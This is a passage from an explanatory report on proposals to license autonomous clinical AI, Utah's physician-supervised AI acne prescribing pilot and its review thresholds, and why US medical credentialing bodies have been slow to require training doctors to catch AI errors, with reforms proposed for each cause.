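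In an editorial published with the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" that could replace or supplement FDA clearance. Alon Bergman, Ezekiel Emanuel and Robert Wachter endorsed licensing in a 2026 *JAMA* article, particularly for systems that carry out tasks without human supervision, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*. They argue that the shortage of clinicians creates an urgent demand for such systems, according to Hodges (2026), *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*.

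A licence could also make AI harder to regulate. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would require a supermajority for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The think tank wants to stop doctors from blocking competitors, and it is reasonable to worry about this in any profession that helps write its own rules. But the bill would also require a supermajority for restrictions based on evidence of harm.

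### The AMA's framework for agentic AI

On 13 October 2026 the AMA released a framework for agentic AI that follows some of the same logic without creating a licence. In its central principle, "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Kallur summarises its four topics, which a clinic could apply to an AI agent that adjusts insulin doses between visits:

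1. Function. The clinic specifies the task, the patients and the setting, such as adults with type 2 diabetes at home.
2. Evidence and risk. It examines the agent's performance, safety and benefit, how well the evidence fits its own patients, and what remains uncertain. An insulin overdose can kill, so the clinic should demand more evidence than it would for an agent that drafts notes.
3. Authority and oversight. It decides what the agent may do and who watches it. The agent might make small changes alone and ask a doctor about larger ones.
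4. Accountability. It assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

The AMA recommends revisiting the second and third topics often, so an agent's authority can shrink as well as grow. But the framework is not binding, and Kallur doesn't mention how much evidence is enough. One clinic might widen the agent's authority after 50 good decisions and another after 5,000.

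The AMA also says in the title of a press release that AI "can augment physicians but don't call it doctor". According to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), a reposted news article, AMA delegates voted to seek laws requiring AI tools to work at the direction of the treating physician, and asked the association to study how regulators might license autonomous AI.

These positions are compatible as long as AI earns authority only under a physician's supervision, but they would conflict if evidence showed that some task is done better without a physician. The AMA would then have to follow the evidence or defend the physician's role on other grounds, such as accountability or patients' wishes.

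### Utah's acne pilot

Utah's agreements with AI companies temporarily adjust a rule for one product, and the state stresses that they are not licences. But *Healthcare AI*, the state's presentation to the medical licensing board, lists a "physician licensure" model with a digital residency among four long-term options.

The first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of existing prescriptions. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal in the first phase. The office has since changed the requirement for ending that phase from 250 renewals in total to 250 for each group of drugs. Under the original rule, renewals for blood pressure drugs could have helped qualify the AI to renew antidepressants.

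The pilot with Nolla Health, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI starts new treatment. Adults with mild to moderate acne scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The state's "hard stops" require the software to block or refer certain patients, including minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

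| Patients | What the physician does | Nearest equivalent for a new doctor | What the physician must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | A supervisor approves a trainee's orders | Diagnose from the photographs and history, and tell an unsafe choice from one that merely differs from their own |
| Next 400 | Reviews prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them | A colleague reads a new doctor's records | Spot the errors that need action, reach the patient and stop the treatment |
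| After 500 | Checks at least 10% each month | The hospital's continuing review | Recognise a pattern in a few cases and know when to check many more |

The table's intervals match those in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. The state also requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage, but news reports mention only one.

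In some ways this is closer supervision than a newly appointed doctor gets. Many hospitals let surgeons operate alone with a robot after a handful of observed cases, whereas physicians check 100 of Nolla's patients before the AI prescribes alone. The company's medical adviser told KSL that it had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). But a new doctor has years of training in the rest of medicine. Colleagues who see a dermatologist treat acne well can therefore assume, as they cannot with the software, that the dermatologist would also recognise rosacea, which looks similar.

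To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops. The agreement rate depends on the reviewer as well as the AI. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, and a single lenient reviewer catches half of its errors and never overrides a correct choice. They will agree 95% of the time, and the AI will pass. A better AI, right in 98% of cases, could fail if its reviewer also catches half of the errors but wrongly overrides 5% of correct choices, which lowers agreement to 94.1%. Adding a second physician makes it harder for a weak AI to pass, but a good AI will also fail more often if either physician's objection counts as disagreement.

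How often physicians agree with an AI also depends on what they are asked to do. A physician asked to approve a prescription for a cream will accept any of several reasonable ones, while a physician who first writes down their own choice will often pick a different cream. The State of Utah says that reviewers in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but reviewers who see the AI's answer first may make the same mistakes it does.

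The hard-stop test needs many patients who should trigger a hard stop. If only ten of the first 100 should, a system that misses one in five would still have an 11% chance of catching all ten. The state wants a perfect record over hundreds of cases, which would make passing by luck much less likely, but HealthDay and KSL both report a first stage of only 100 patients.

By the last stage, the reviewer sees very few errors. A small monthly sample may well contain none, even if some patients are getting the wrong prescription. Patients' complaints might reveal more than the sample. Under the agreement, the system returns to full physician review after a severe adverse event.

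Utah's process for qualifying the AI still depends on qualified reviewers. The reviewing physicians need a Utah licence, but the state does not mention dermatology training or any test of how many planted errors they catch. A physician chosen by the licensing board does oversee the reviews. A licensed physician also remains the prescriber of record, even for prescriptions that no physician has read. Bressman's rule on liability is meant to end that arrangement.

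John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI systems that practise medicine must meet standards as high as those for humans, and that he doubts they can. His demand for equal standards is an argument for licensing these systems, and a licensing test could check whether his doubt is justified.

### The case for AI alone

The August 2026 *JAMA* article by Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla makes the opposite prediction. In the opening that Khosla Ventures has published, the argument runs roughly as follows:

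1. Generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, which are drawing out relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while reliance on it threatens doctors' skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also does better than humans and AI together.
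4. Doctors who step in to correct the AI will therefore probably make care worse.

The article's forecast is that superior autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030.

Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in this conclusion. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* identifies Neal Khosla as chief executive of Curai Health, which provides online care using AI, and Vinod Khosla as the founder of Khosla Ventures, which invests in technology companies. This is a reason to check their choice of evidence, but it does not make the argument wrong. The AMA also has an interest in the question, because it represents physicians, whose work AI might replace.

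The first premise is fairly strong for the tasks as researchers have tested them. GPT-4 outscored doctors on written cases in 2023, and models have improved greatly since. These results are less certain to carry over to patients. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who use it on complex reasoning, but compares such studies to licensing examinations, which isolate reasoning from the rest of practice. Sumant Ranji's objection about patients' outcomes also applies.

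Whyte's replies are less convincing. He asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people would not, but the article is about cognitive tasks, and such a patient also needs blood tests, an ECG and perhaps a procedure. He also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a doctor should overrule a better diagnosis from an AI.

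The second premise's claim that models keep improving is hard to dispute, but its claim about deskilling is weaker. The Norwegian colonoscopy study found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI, and hospitals could counter any loss by having doctors practice.

The third premise matters most and is the easiest to challenge. A doctor who accepted every output would do as well as the AI alone, so the two together do worse only when the doctor's wrongful overrides outweigh the errors the doctor fixes. Training might change how often doctors do each. The article may well be right about today's untrained reviewers, but it cannot show what trained ones would do. The result also depends on which cases doctors review. People improved on a stronger AI system's fact-checking when they decided only the cases where its confidence was low.

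Even so, the fourth premise will probably hold for some tasks, because when a system is very accurate, even a few wrong overrides can make a reviewer do more harm than good. Probably no course could make most doctors that restrained, and removing the review might be cheaper and safer.

### What oversight training would be for

If the article is right, fewer doctors would check routine outputs, and those who did would mostly need to learn when to leave them unchanged. People would still have to establish that an AI system is better than doctors at a given task before it works alone, and keep checking afterwards. Under Bressman's scheme, that means writing the examinations, supervising the pilots and investigating complaints. These jobs need fewer people than checking every case, but an examiner who passes a flawed model affects every patient it treats, not just the one affected when a reviewer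 misses a prescription error.

Doctors would also get the cases that AI hands over. In Nolla's pilot those include severe acne and patients whose treatment doesn't work, so the doctors' remaining patients would be harder to treat on average. Doctors who start a three-year residency in July 2027 will finish in 2030. Even if the article's forecast is right, AI might by then be ready to work alone on some tasks but still need checking on others, and doctors would have to know which. epocrates points out that payment, liability and regulation still assume a clinician, and that medical schools still train students for tasks the article expects AI to take over.

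Dropping those tasks from training would make it harder for future examiners to judge the software. Nolla's medical adviser hopes that AI will free dermatologists to concentrate on melanoma, but dermatologists learn what an unusual rash looks like partly by seeing hundreds of ordinary ones. Examiners will also have to judge whether the next version of the software still recognises ordinary rashes. Residency programmes might therefore have to reserve some routine cases for trainees to diagnose unaided, even when the software would diagnose them better.

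## Why credentialing has been slow to change

The share of US physicians with AI in their practice nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026, but none of the bodies that qualify them yet requires proof that they can catch an AI system's errors. Educators and regulators attribute the delay to several problems. Some affect only one body, so it helps to check whether the others have moved any faster.

### Slow revision cycles

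ACGME policy calls for a major revision of each set of residency requirements every ten years. *Building on the Foundation of The Next Accreditation System* (Klingensmith, Malloy and Kirk, 2024) sets out the plan for the current rewrite of the common requirements. Staff began organising themes in late 2023 and planned literature reviews for 2024. A task force would gather position papers and testimony through 2025, draft the text in mid-2026 and take public comments. The board would approve a final version by early 2027, giving programmes more than a year to prepare for July 2028.

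A subject that becomes important midway through the process can easily get little attention. The planned literature reviews covered work hours, bias in assessment, telemedicine and patient handovers, but not AI. When the ACGME (2025) surveyed teachers and residents that November, AI came last of eight topics.

Revising the requirements for a single specialty takes about as long. Work on new emergency medicine requirements began with a literature search and a planning workshop in 2022 (ACGME presentation, 2026). The new requirements will take effect in July 2028, according to *Program Requirements Approved by the ACGME Board of Directors*, a notice from CORD, the association of emergency residency directors.

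However, the ACGME can act much faster when it wants to. Klingensmith and colleagues list smaller revisions in 2011, 2015, 2016, 2021, 2022 and 2023. In February 2026 the ACGME suspended enforcement of several rules with immediate effect (ACGME, 2026). According to an ACGME bulletin, it also took comments on new nutrition requirements until May 2026 and planned to put the requirements to its board in September, to take effect in July 2027. In August 2025, federal health and education officials had publicly pressed medical educators to teach more nutrition, but nobody with similar power has pressed them about AI oversight.

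The ACGME's ten-year cycle helps explain when it will first mention AI, but not why the mention is so short. Slow cycles also don't explain why none of the other bodies tests AI oversight. The LCME publishes new standards for medical schools every year, volunteers revise the licensing examination every year, and hospitals can change their criteria for privileges at any time.

### One student's timeline

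Consider a student who enters medical school in August 2026, takes the usual four years and then trains for three years in family medicine:

| Date | Stage | What the rules require about AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Starts medical school | Nothing explicit |
| July 2027 | About to start second year | The school must teach the appropriate use of AI |
| 2028 to 2030 | Sits Steps 1 and 2 of the licensing examination | Apparently nothing |
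| July 2030 | Starts residency | The programme must teach about technology, with AI as an example, if the ACGME adopts its proposal |
| July 2033 | Starts independent practice | No licensing or specialty board yet requires a test of oversight |
| About 2038 | Five years into practice | The ACGME's next major revision is due |

The new rules will therefore apply to this student for three years of medical school and all of residency. But their requirements are so general that no one may have measured how many AI errors the student catches by 2033. Outside checks may also come late, because if the LCME visits the school just before its AI requirement starts, the student may have been in practice for two years by the next full visit.

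Doctors slightly ahead of this student will miss the new rules. Someone who began a three-year residency in July 2025 will finish on 30 June 2028, the day before the ACGME's new requirements are due to take effect, and may practise until the 2060s. Doctors who go on to a fellowship (further training in a subspecialty such as cardiology) come under a separate version of the requirements. The ACGME was still collecting opinions on that version in summer 2026, according to the Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *ACGME Opens Fellowship CPR Stakeholder Survey* (2026).

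### Credentials for people, software by version

Medical credentials are tied to a person or a procedure and last for years, while a developer may change an AI model several times between renewals. If a body certified doctors on one version, the certificate could be out of date before the study guide was published.

Aviation regulators handle a similar problem by dividing the credential. An airline pilot holds a general licence and a separate rating for each type of large aircraft, and regulators decide how much extra training each new variant needs. For the Boeing 737 MAX, US regulators accepted a short computer course for pilots who already flew the previous 737, but it left out new software that could push the plane's nose down. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A hospital that relied on an AI vendor to describe its own updates would run the same risk.

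Frequent software updates are a good reason to keep product names out of national standards, but a weaker reason to leave out oversight skills. A medical licence already lets doctors prescribe drugs that reach the market after they qualify, because regulators expect them to learn about each new drug. Checking an AI-written draft against the patient's record remains useful after the software changes, even if the errors are different.

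### No agreed test

An accreditor would need a way to recognise competent oversight before requiring it. Educators have no validated test for it, and a test short enough to be practical measures an individual poorly. A specialty board that failed a doctor on such a test could expect an appeal. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* also argues that courses on AI will need validated measures.

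The lack of a precise way to measure oversight skill explains why no board sets a pass mark for it, but not why accreditors require so little practice. Accreditors often require other skills that nobody can measure precisely. Residency programmes must assess professionalism, for example, and mostly rely on teachers' ratings.

The lack of a test delays the requirement, and test developers have little reason to write and validate hundreds of cases if no school or board has to use them.

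### Teachers who never learned it

Most of today's clinical teachers trained before hospitals used much AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Internal Medicine Clerkship* (Kumar, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the directors of student internal medicine placements at US medical schools. Between September and December 2024, 113 of 141 schools responded. Most of these directors (58.8%) thought it somewhat or very important to include AI in the curriculum, but none taught it in their own placement. Even if all 28 schools that did not respond had taught it, they would have made up only about 20% of the 141.

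Among respondents, 84.2% named teachers' limited knowledge of AI as a barrier, and 75.4% named their own. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, a review, found too few capable instructors even in radiology, the specialty with the most AI products. Many learners had gained their knowledge of AI from social media, online videos and one another.

These are the barriers people report, and removing them might not be enough. A director who considers AI a low priority may find it easier to cite colleagues' lack of knowledge than to say so. The survey of directors is also becoming dated, because doctors' use of AI has grown so much since. Still, a supervisor who cannot recognise a chatbot's mistake will struggle to teach a resident to find it, so lack of knowledge is a credible explanation for slow change in schools and residencies. It applies less to specialty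 boards, which need only a small group of experts to write questions.

Some educators are trying to prepare the teachers. Pylman, Lowry and colleagues (2025) drew up AI competencies for medical teachers in *CGEA Artificial Intelligence Framework for Educators*, and these shaped a national webinar series. *Advancing AI Competency in Graduate Medical Education* proposes that residency programmes give one teacher protected time to develop AI training and teach colleagues. That teacher could run an exercise with planted errors without being an AI expert, because the answer key shows where the errors are.

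### Full curricula

Adding a subject usually means giving less time to another. *Medical students' and faculty members' perceptions and experiences of AI integration*, a review of interviews and similar studies, identifies three main barriers, which are overwhelming curricula, poor knowledge of AI, and the low priority that schools give it. In *Perceptions, Attitudes, and Use of AI by Medical Students*, a French survey, 651 of 1,342 students preferred to learn about AI outside the formal curriculum and 586 preferred to learn about it within the curriculum. Some of the others said their programme was already too heavy.

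But a "full" timetable often means that a new subject ranks below those already on it. Telehealth, the care of patients by video or phone, is a useful comparison because the AAMC published competencies for it in 2021. *National Survey of Telemedicine Curricula Among Emergency Medicine Residencies* (Reisig, Gwee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed programme directors starting in September 2023. Only five of the 67 programmes that responded had a formal curriculum. Of the 62 directors without one, 76% said telehealth was not a priority and 65% said their teachers lacked the expertise. Only 24% of the country's programmes responded, so the exact shares are uncertain.

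The share of medical schools with required AI teaching rose sharply in a single year, so schools can make room for it when they want to. Teaching oversight would also take less new time than a course on machine learning. The ACGME (2026) proposal would require residents to attend scheduled sessions on interpreting medical literature, and a programme could use some of those sessions to check an AI answer against the studies it cites.

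### Authority split among many bodies

Because US credentialing is divided among several bodies, each can wait for another to act. Schools can wait until the licensing examination covers a subject, while examiners wait until schools teach it. A residency programme can wait for its specialty board, and a hospital can assume that board certification already covers the subject.

Some of this has happened in telehealth training. In the survey by Reisig and colleagues, 40% of the directors without a curriculum did not know that the AAMC's telehealth competencies existed. One respondent noted that the specialty's board did not require telehealth. The AAMC's new AI competencies could also be overlooked if no accreditor or examiner adopts them. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* (2025) also lists accreditation standards and licensing examination content among the demands that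 compete with new teaching.

The United Kingdom provides a partial test of this explanation because its General Medical Council combines several roles that separate bodies hold in the United States. The council therefore has much less need to wait for other bodies, but it does not appear to have a separate standard for AI oversight either. Splitting authority probably slows change in the United States, but the British example suggests that unifying it would not be enough.

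A divided system also has an advantage, because one determined body can go first. Emergency doctors did this with bedside ultrasound.

### Hospitals that want AI quickly

An AI scribe can save a hospital time from the first week. Training takes doctors away from patients immediately, and it prevents errors that the hospital might never have traced to the AI. Hospitals train new staff to use the electronic record because staff can hardly work without knowing how. A doctor can use a scribe or chatbot without training, so a hospital that skips training sees no immediate problem.

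This explanation fits the reviews by CMSS and AAN, which found that governance had fallen behind AI adoption and that practice had moved ahead of education. It also fits *"What Program Directors Think" VI* (Choe, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 survey in which radiology programme directors named a shortage of radiologists, high workloads that crowd out teaching, and disengaged teachers among their greatest challenges. If radiologists use the time AI saves to read more scans, they will not gain time to teach residents how to check the AI.

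The telehealth survey suggests that using a technology encourages departments to teach it but doesn't ensure that they will. Four of the 17 emergency departments that offered telehealth had a curriculum in it, compared with one of the 46 that did not offer it.

This evidence is indirect. None of these surveys asked hospital executives why they had or had not trained their staff, and some executives may believe that doctors can already judge AI output. But the explanation also applies to hospitals, which have no ten-year cycle and can act without anyone's permission.

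### How long bedside ultrasound took

As with AI, doctors began using ultrasound before the rules covered it. An emergency doctor who suspects internal bleeding can scan the patient's abdomen at the bedside instead of waiting for a radiologist. *Point of Care Ultrasound Literature Primer* dates the first description of bedside ultrasound in the emergency medicine literature to 1988 and its first endorsement by the American College of Emergency Physicians to 1990.

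Emergency residencies then began to teach ultrasound, according to *Ultrasonography in the emergency department*, but the college's supporters had to settle disputes with radiologists and cardiologists over who should scan and who should be paid for it. In 2001 the college published guidelines that covered seven uses, including trauma, pregnancy and the heart. *Impact of a Basic and Advanced Point-of-Care Ultrasound Training Program* reports that the ACGME's emergency medicine committee made ultrasound a residency milestone ten years later. The milestone came about 23 years after the first description.

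| | Bedside ultrasound in emergency medicine | Chatbots in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Early use | 1988 | Late 2022, with ChatGPT |
| National guidance on skills | 2001 | 2026, from the AAMC |
| Place in ACGME expectations for residents | About 2011 | Proposed for 2028, as an example |
| Years from early use to that point | About 23 | Under 6 |

By this count, AI is moving through the system about four times as fast as ultrasound did. But the count depends on the starting date. The Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and the ACGME's proposed mention of AI would come 30 years later. Residents also had to demonstrate skill in ultrasound, whereas AI would be an example of technology that programmes teach about. And AI has spread much faster, so more doctors are using it without training than ever used ultrasound without training.

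Emergency doctors also had a stronger reason to set training standards for ultrasound, because they had to persuade sceptical radiologists and cardiologists that they could scan safely. No other specialty is trying to stop doctors from using chatbots, so nobody demands the same proof. Ultrasound skills were easier to test, because an examiner can watch a doctor obtain an image and compare the doctor's reading with an expert's.

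Requiring ultrasound competence in residency did not close the gaps in training. Many emergency doctors had left residency before ultrasound training became widespread. More than a decade after the ultrasound milestone, Russell, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Design and implementation of a basic and global point of care ultrasound*, were still developing a programme to certify emergency medicine teachers. In anaesthesiology, the ACGME requires competence in ultrasound and the specialty board tests it in a practical examination, but *Point-of-care ultrasound training among anesthesiology residency programs in the United States* finds little standardisation in how residents learn it.

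### The case for waiting

Some of the delay may be sensible. Early rules would probably have emphasised prompt writing, which Tsuei expects to matter less in future. Rules are also hard to remove once programmes have hired staff and built courses around them.

The ACGME has reason to be careful about adding requirements, because they accumulate and it has had to cut them heavily. It cut its common requirements by 23% in 2023 after programmes complained about the administrative burden, according to Klingensmith and colleagues. It now proposes to cut them by another 43%, UA.News reports. If nothing else had changed in between, the new text would be about 44% as long as the version before 2023.

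Defenders of waiting can add that licensing boards and courts already enforce doctors' general duty to be competent. But both usually act after harm has occurred, and neither shows doctors how many errors they miss.

The strongest argument for delay is the lack of evidence that training works. CORD reports that the ACGME's board recently declined to make every emergency medicine residency last four years because it wanted more data. The board could reasonably want more data before requiring an AI course too, since no trial seems to have shown that such courses help doctors catch more errors. The mandatory addiction training also shows how easily clinicians can complete a required course without changing their practice much.

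But waiting for evidence makes sense only if somebody is collecting it. The ACGME left AI out of the literature reviews it planned for 2024, and most studies of AI training still measure participants' confidence. The lack of evidence is a good reason to delay requiring a fixed number of training hours or a detailed list of techniques, but a much weaker reason to delay asking programmes to try a few cases with planted errors and publish the results. Those results would supply the missing evidence.

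### Reforms for each cause

Weak incentives and the lack of a test explain more of the delay than the other causes, because they affect both bodies with slow cycles and those that could have acted in any year. The evidence on incentives is less direct. The survey evidence is clearest for teachers' lack of skill, but that mainly explains the delay in schools and residencies. Slow cycles, full curricula and split authority lengthen the delay but do not account for most of it.

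| Cause | Reform that would address it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed test | A shared bank of cases with planted errors, with new cases each year | Someone has to pay for it before anyone requires it |
| Weak incentives | A hospital accreditation standard that asks for error detection and wrongful override rates | Hospitals may choose easy cases |
| Untrained teachers | National teaching material with answer keys | Teachers still need time to use it |
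| Slow cycles | AI guidance that the ACGME updates yearly, outside the main requirements | Programmes can ignore guidance |
| AI that changes by version | Requirements set by tool, for the few tools that could do serious harm | Hospitals need to know about every update |
| Split authority | An agreed date on which examiners and accreditors both add oversight | The slowest body could delay the rest |
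| Full curricula | Practice with AI errors inside existing ward rounds and literature sessions | Busy supervisors may skip it |

The case bank is probably the best place to start, because schools, boards and hospitals could all use it. Some of the work could come from teachers and residents under the ACGME proposal, which would require core teachers to complete a scholarly activity at least once every three years and residents to complete one before graduating. Creating an assessment tool would count. If 1,000 teachers and residents each wrote and checked five cases, the bank would have 5,000, though experts would still need to review them.

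National teaching material would also suit teachers who lack expertise. In the telehealth survey, 60% of directors without a curriculum wanted online content from a trusted national emergency medicine organisation, making it the most popular kind of help.

Yearly updates could begin before the next major revision, because the ACGME could presumably revise its proposed guidance document without reopening the requirements. According to the ACGME bulletin, it has also drafted nutrition milestones that programmes can use to assess their teaching but do not have to report. Similar milestones for AI oversight would let programmes find out which cases are too easy or unfair before any resident's career depended on the result.
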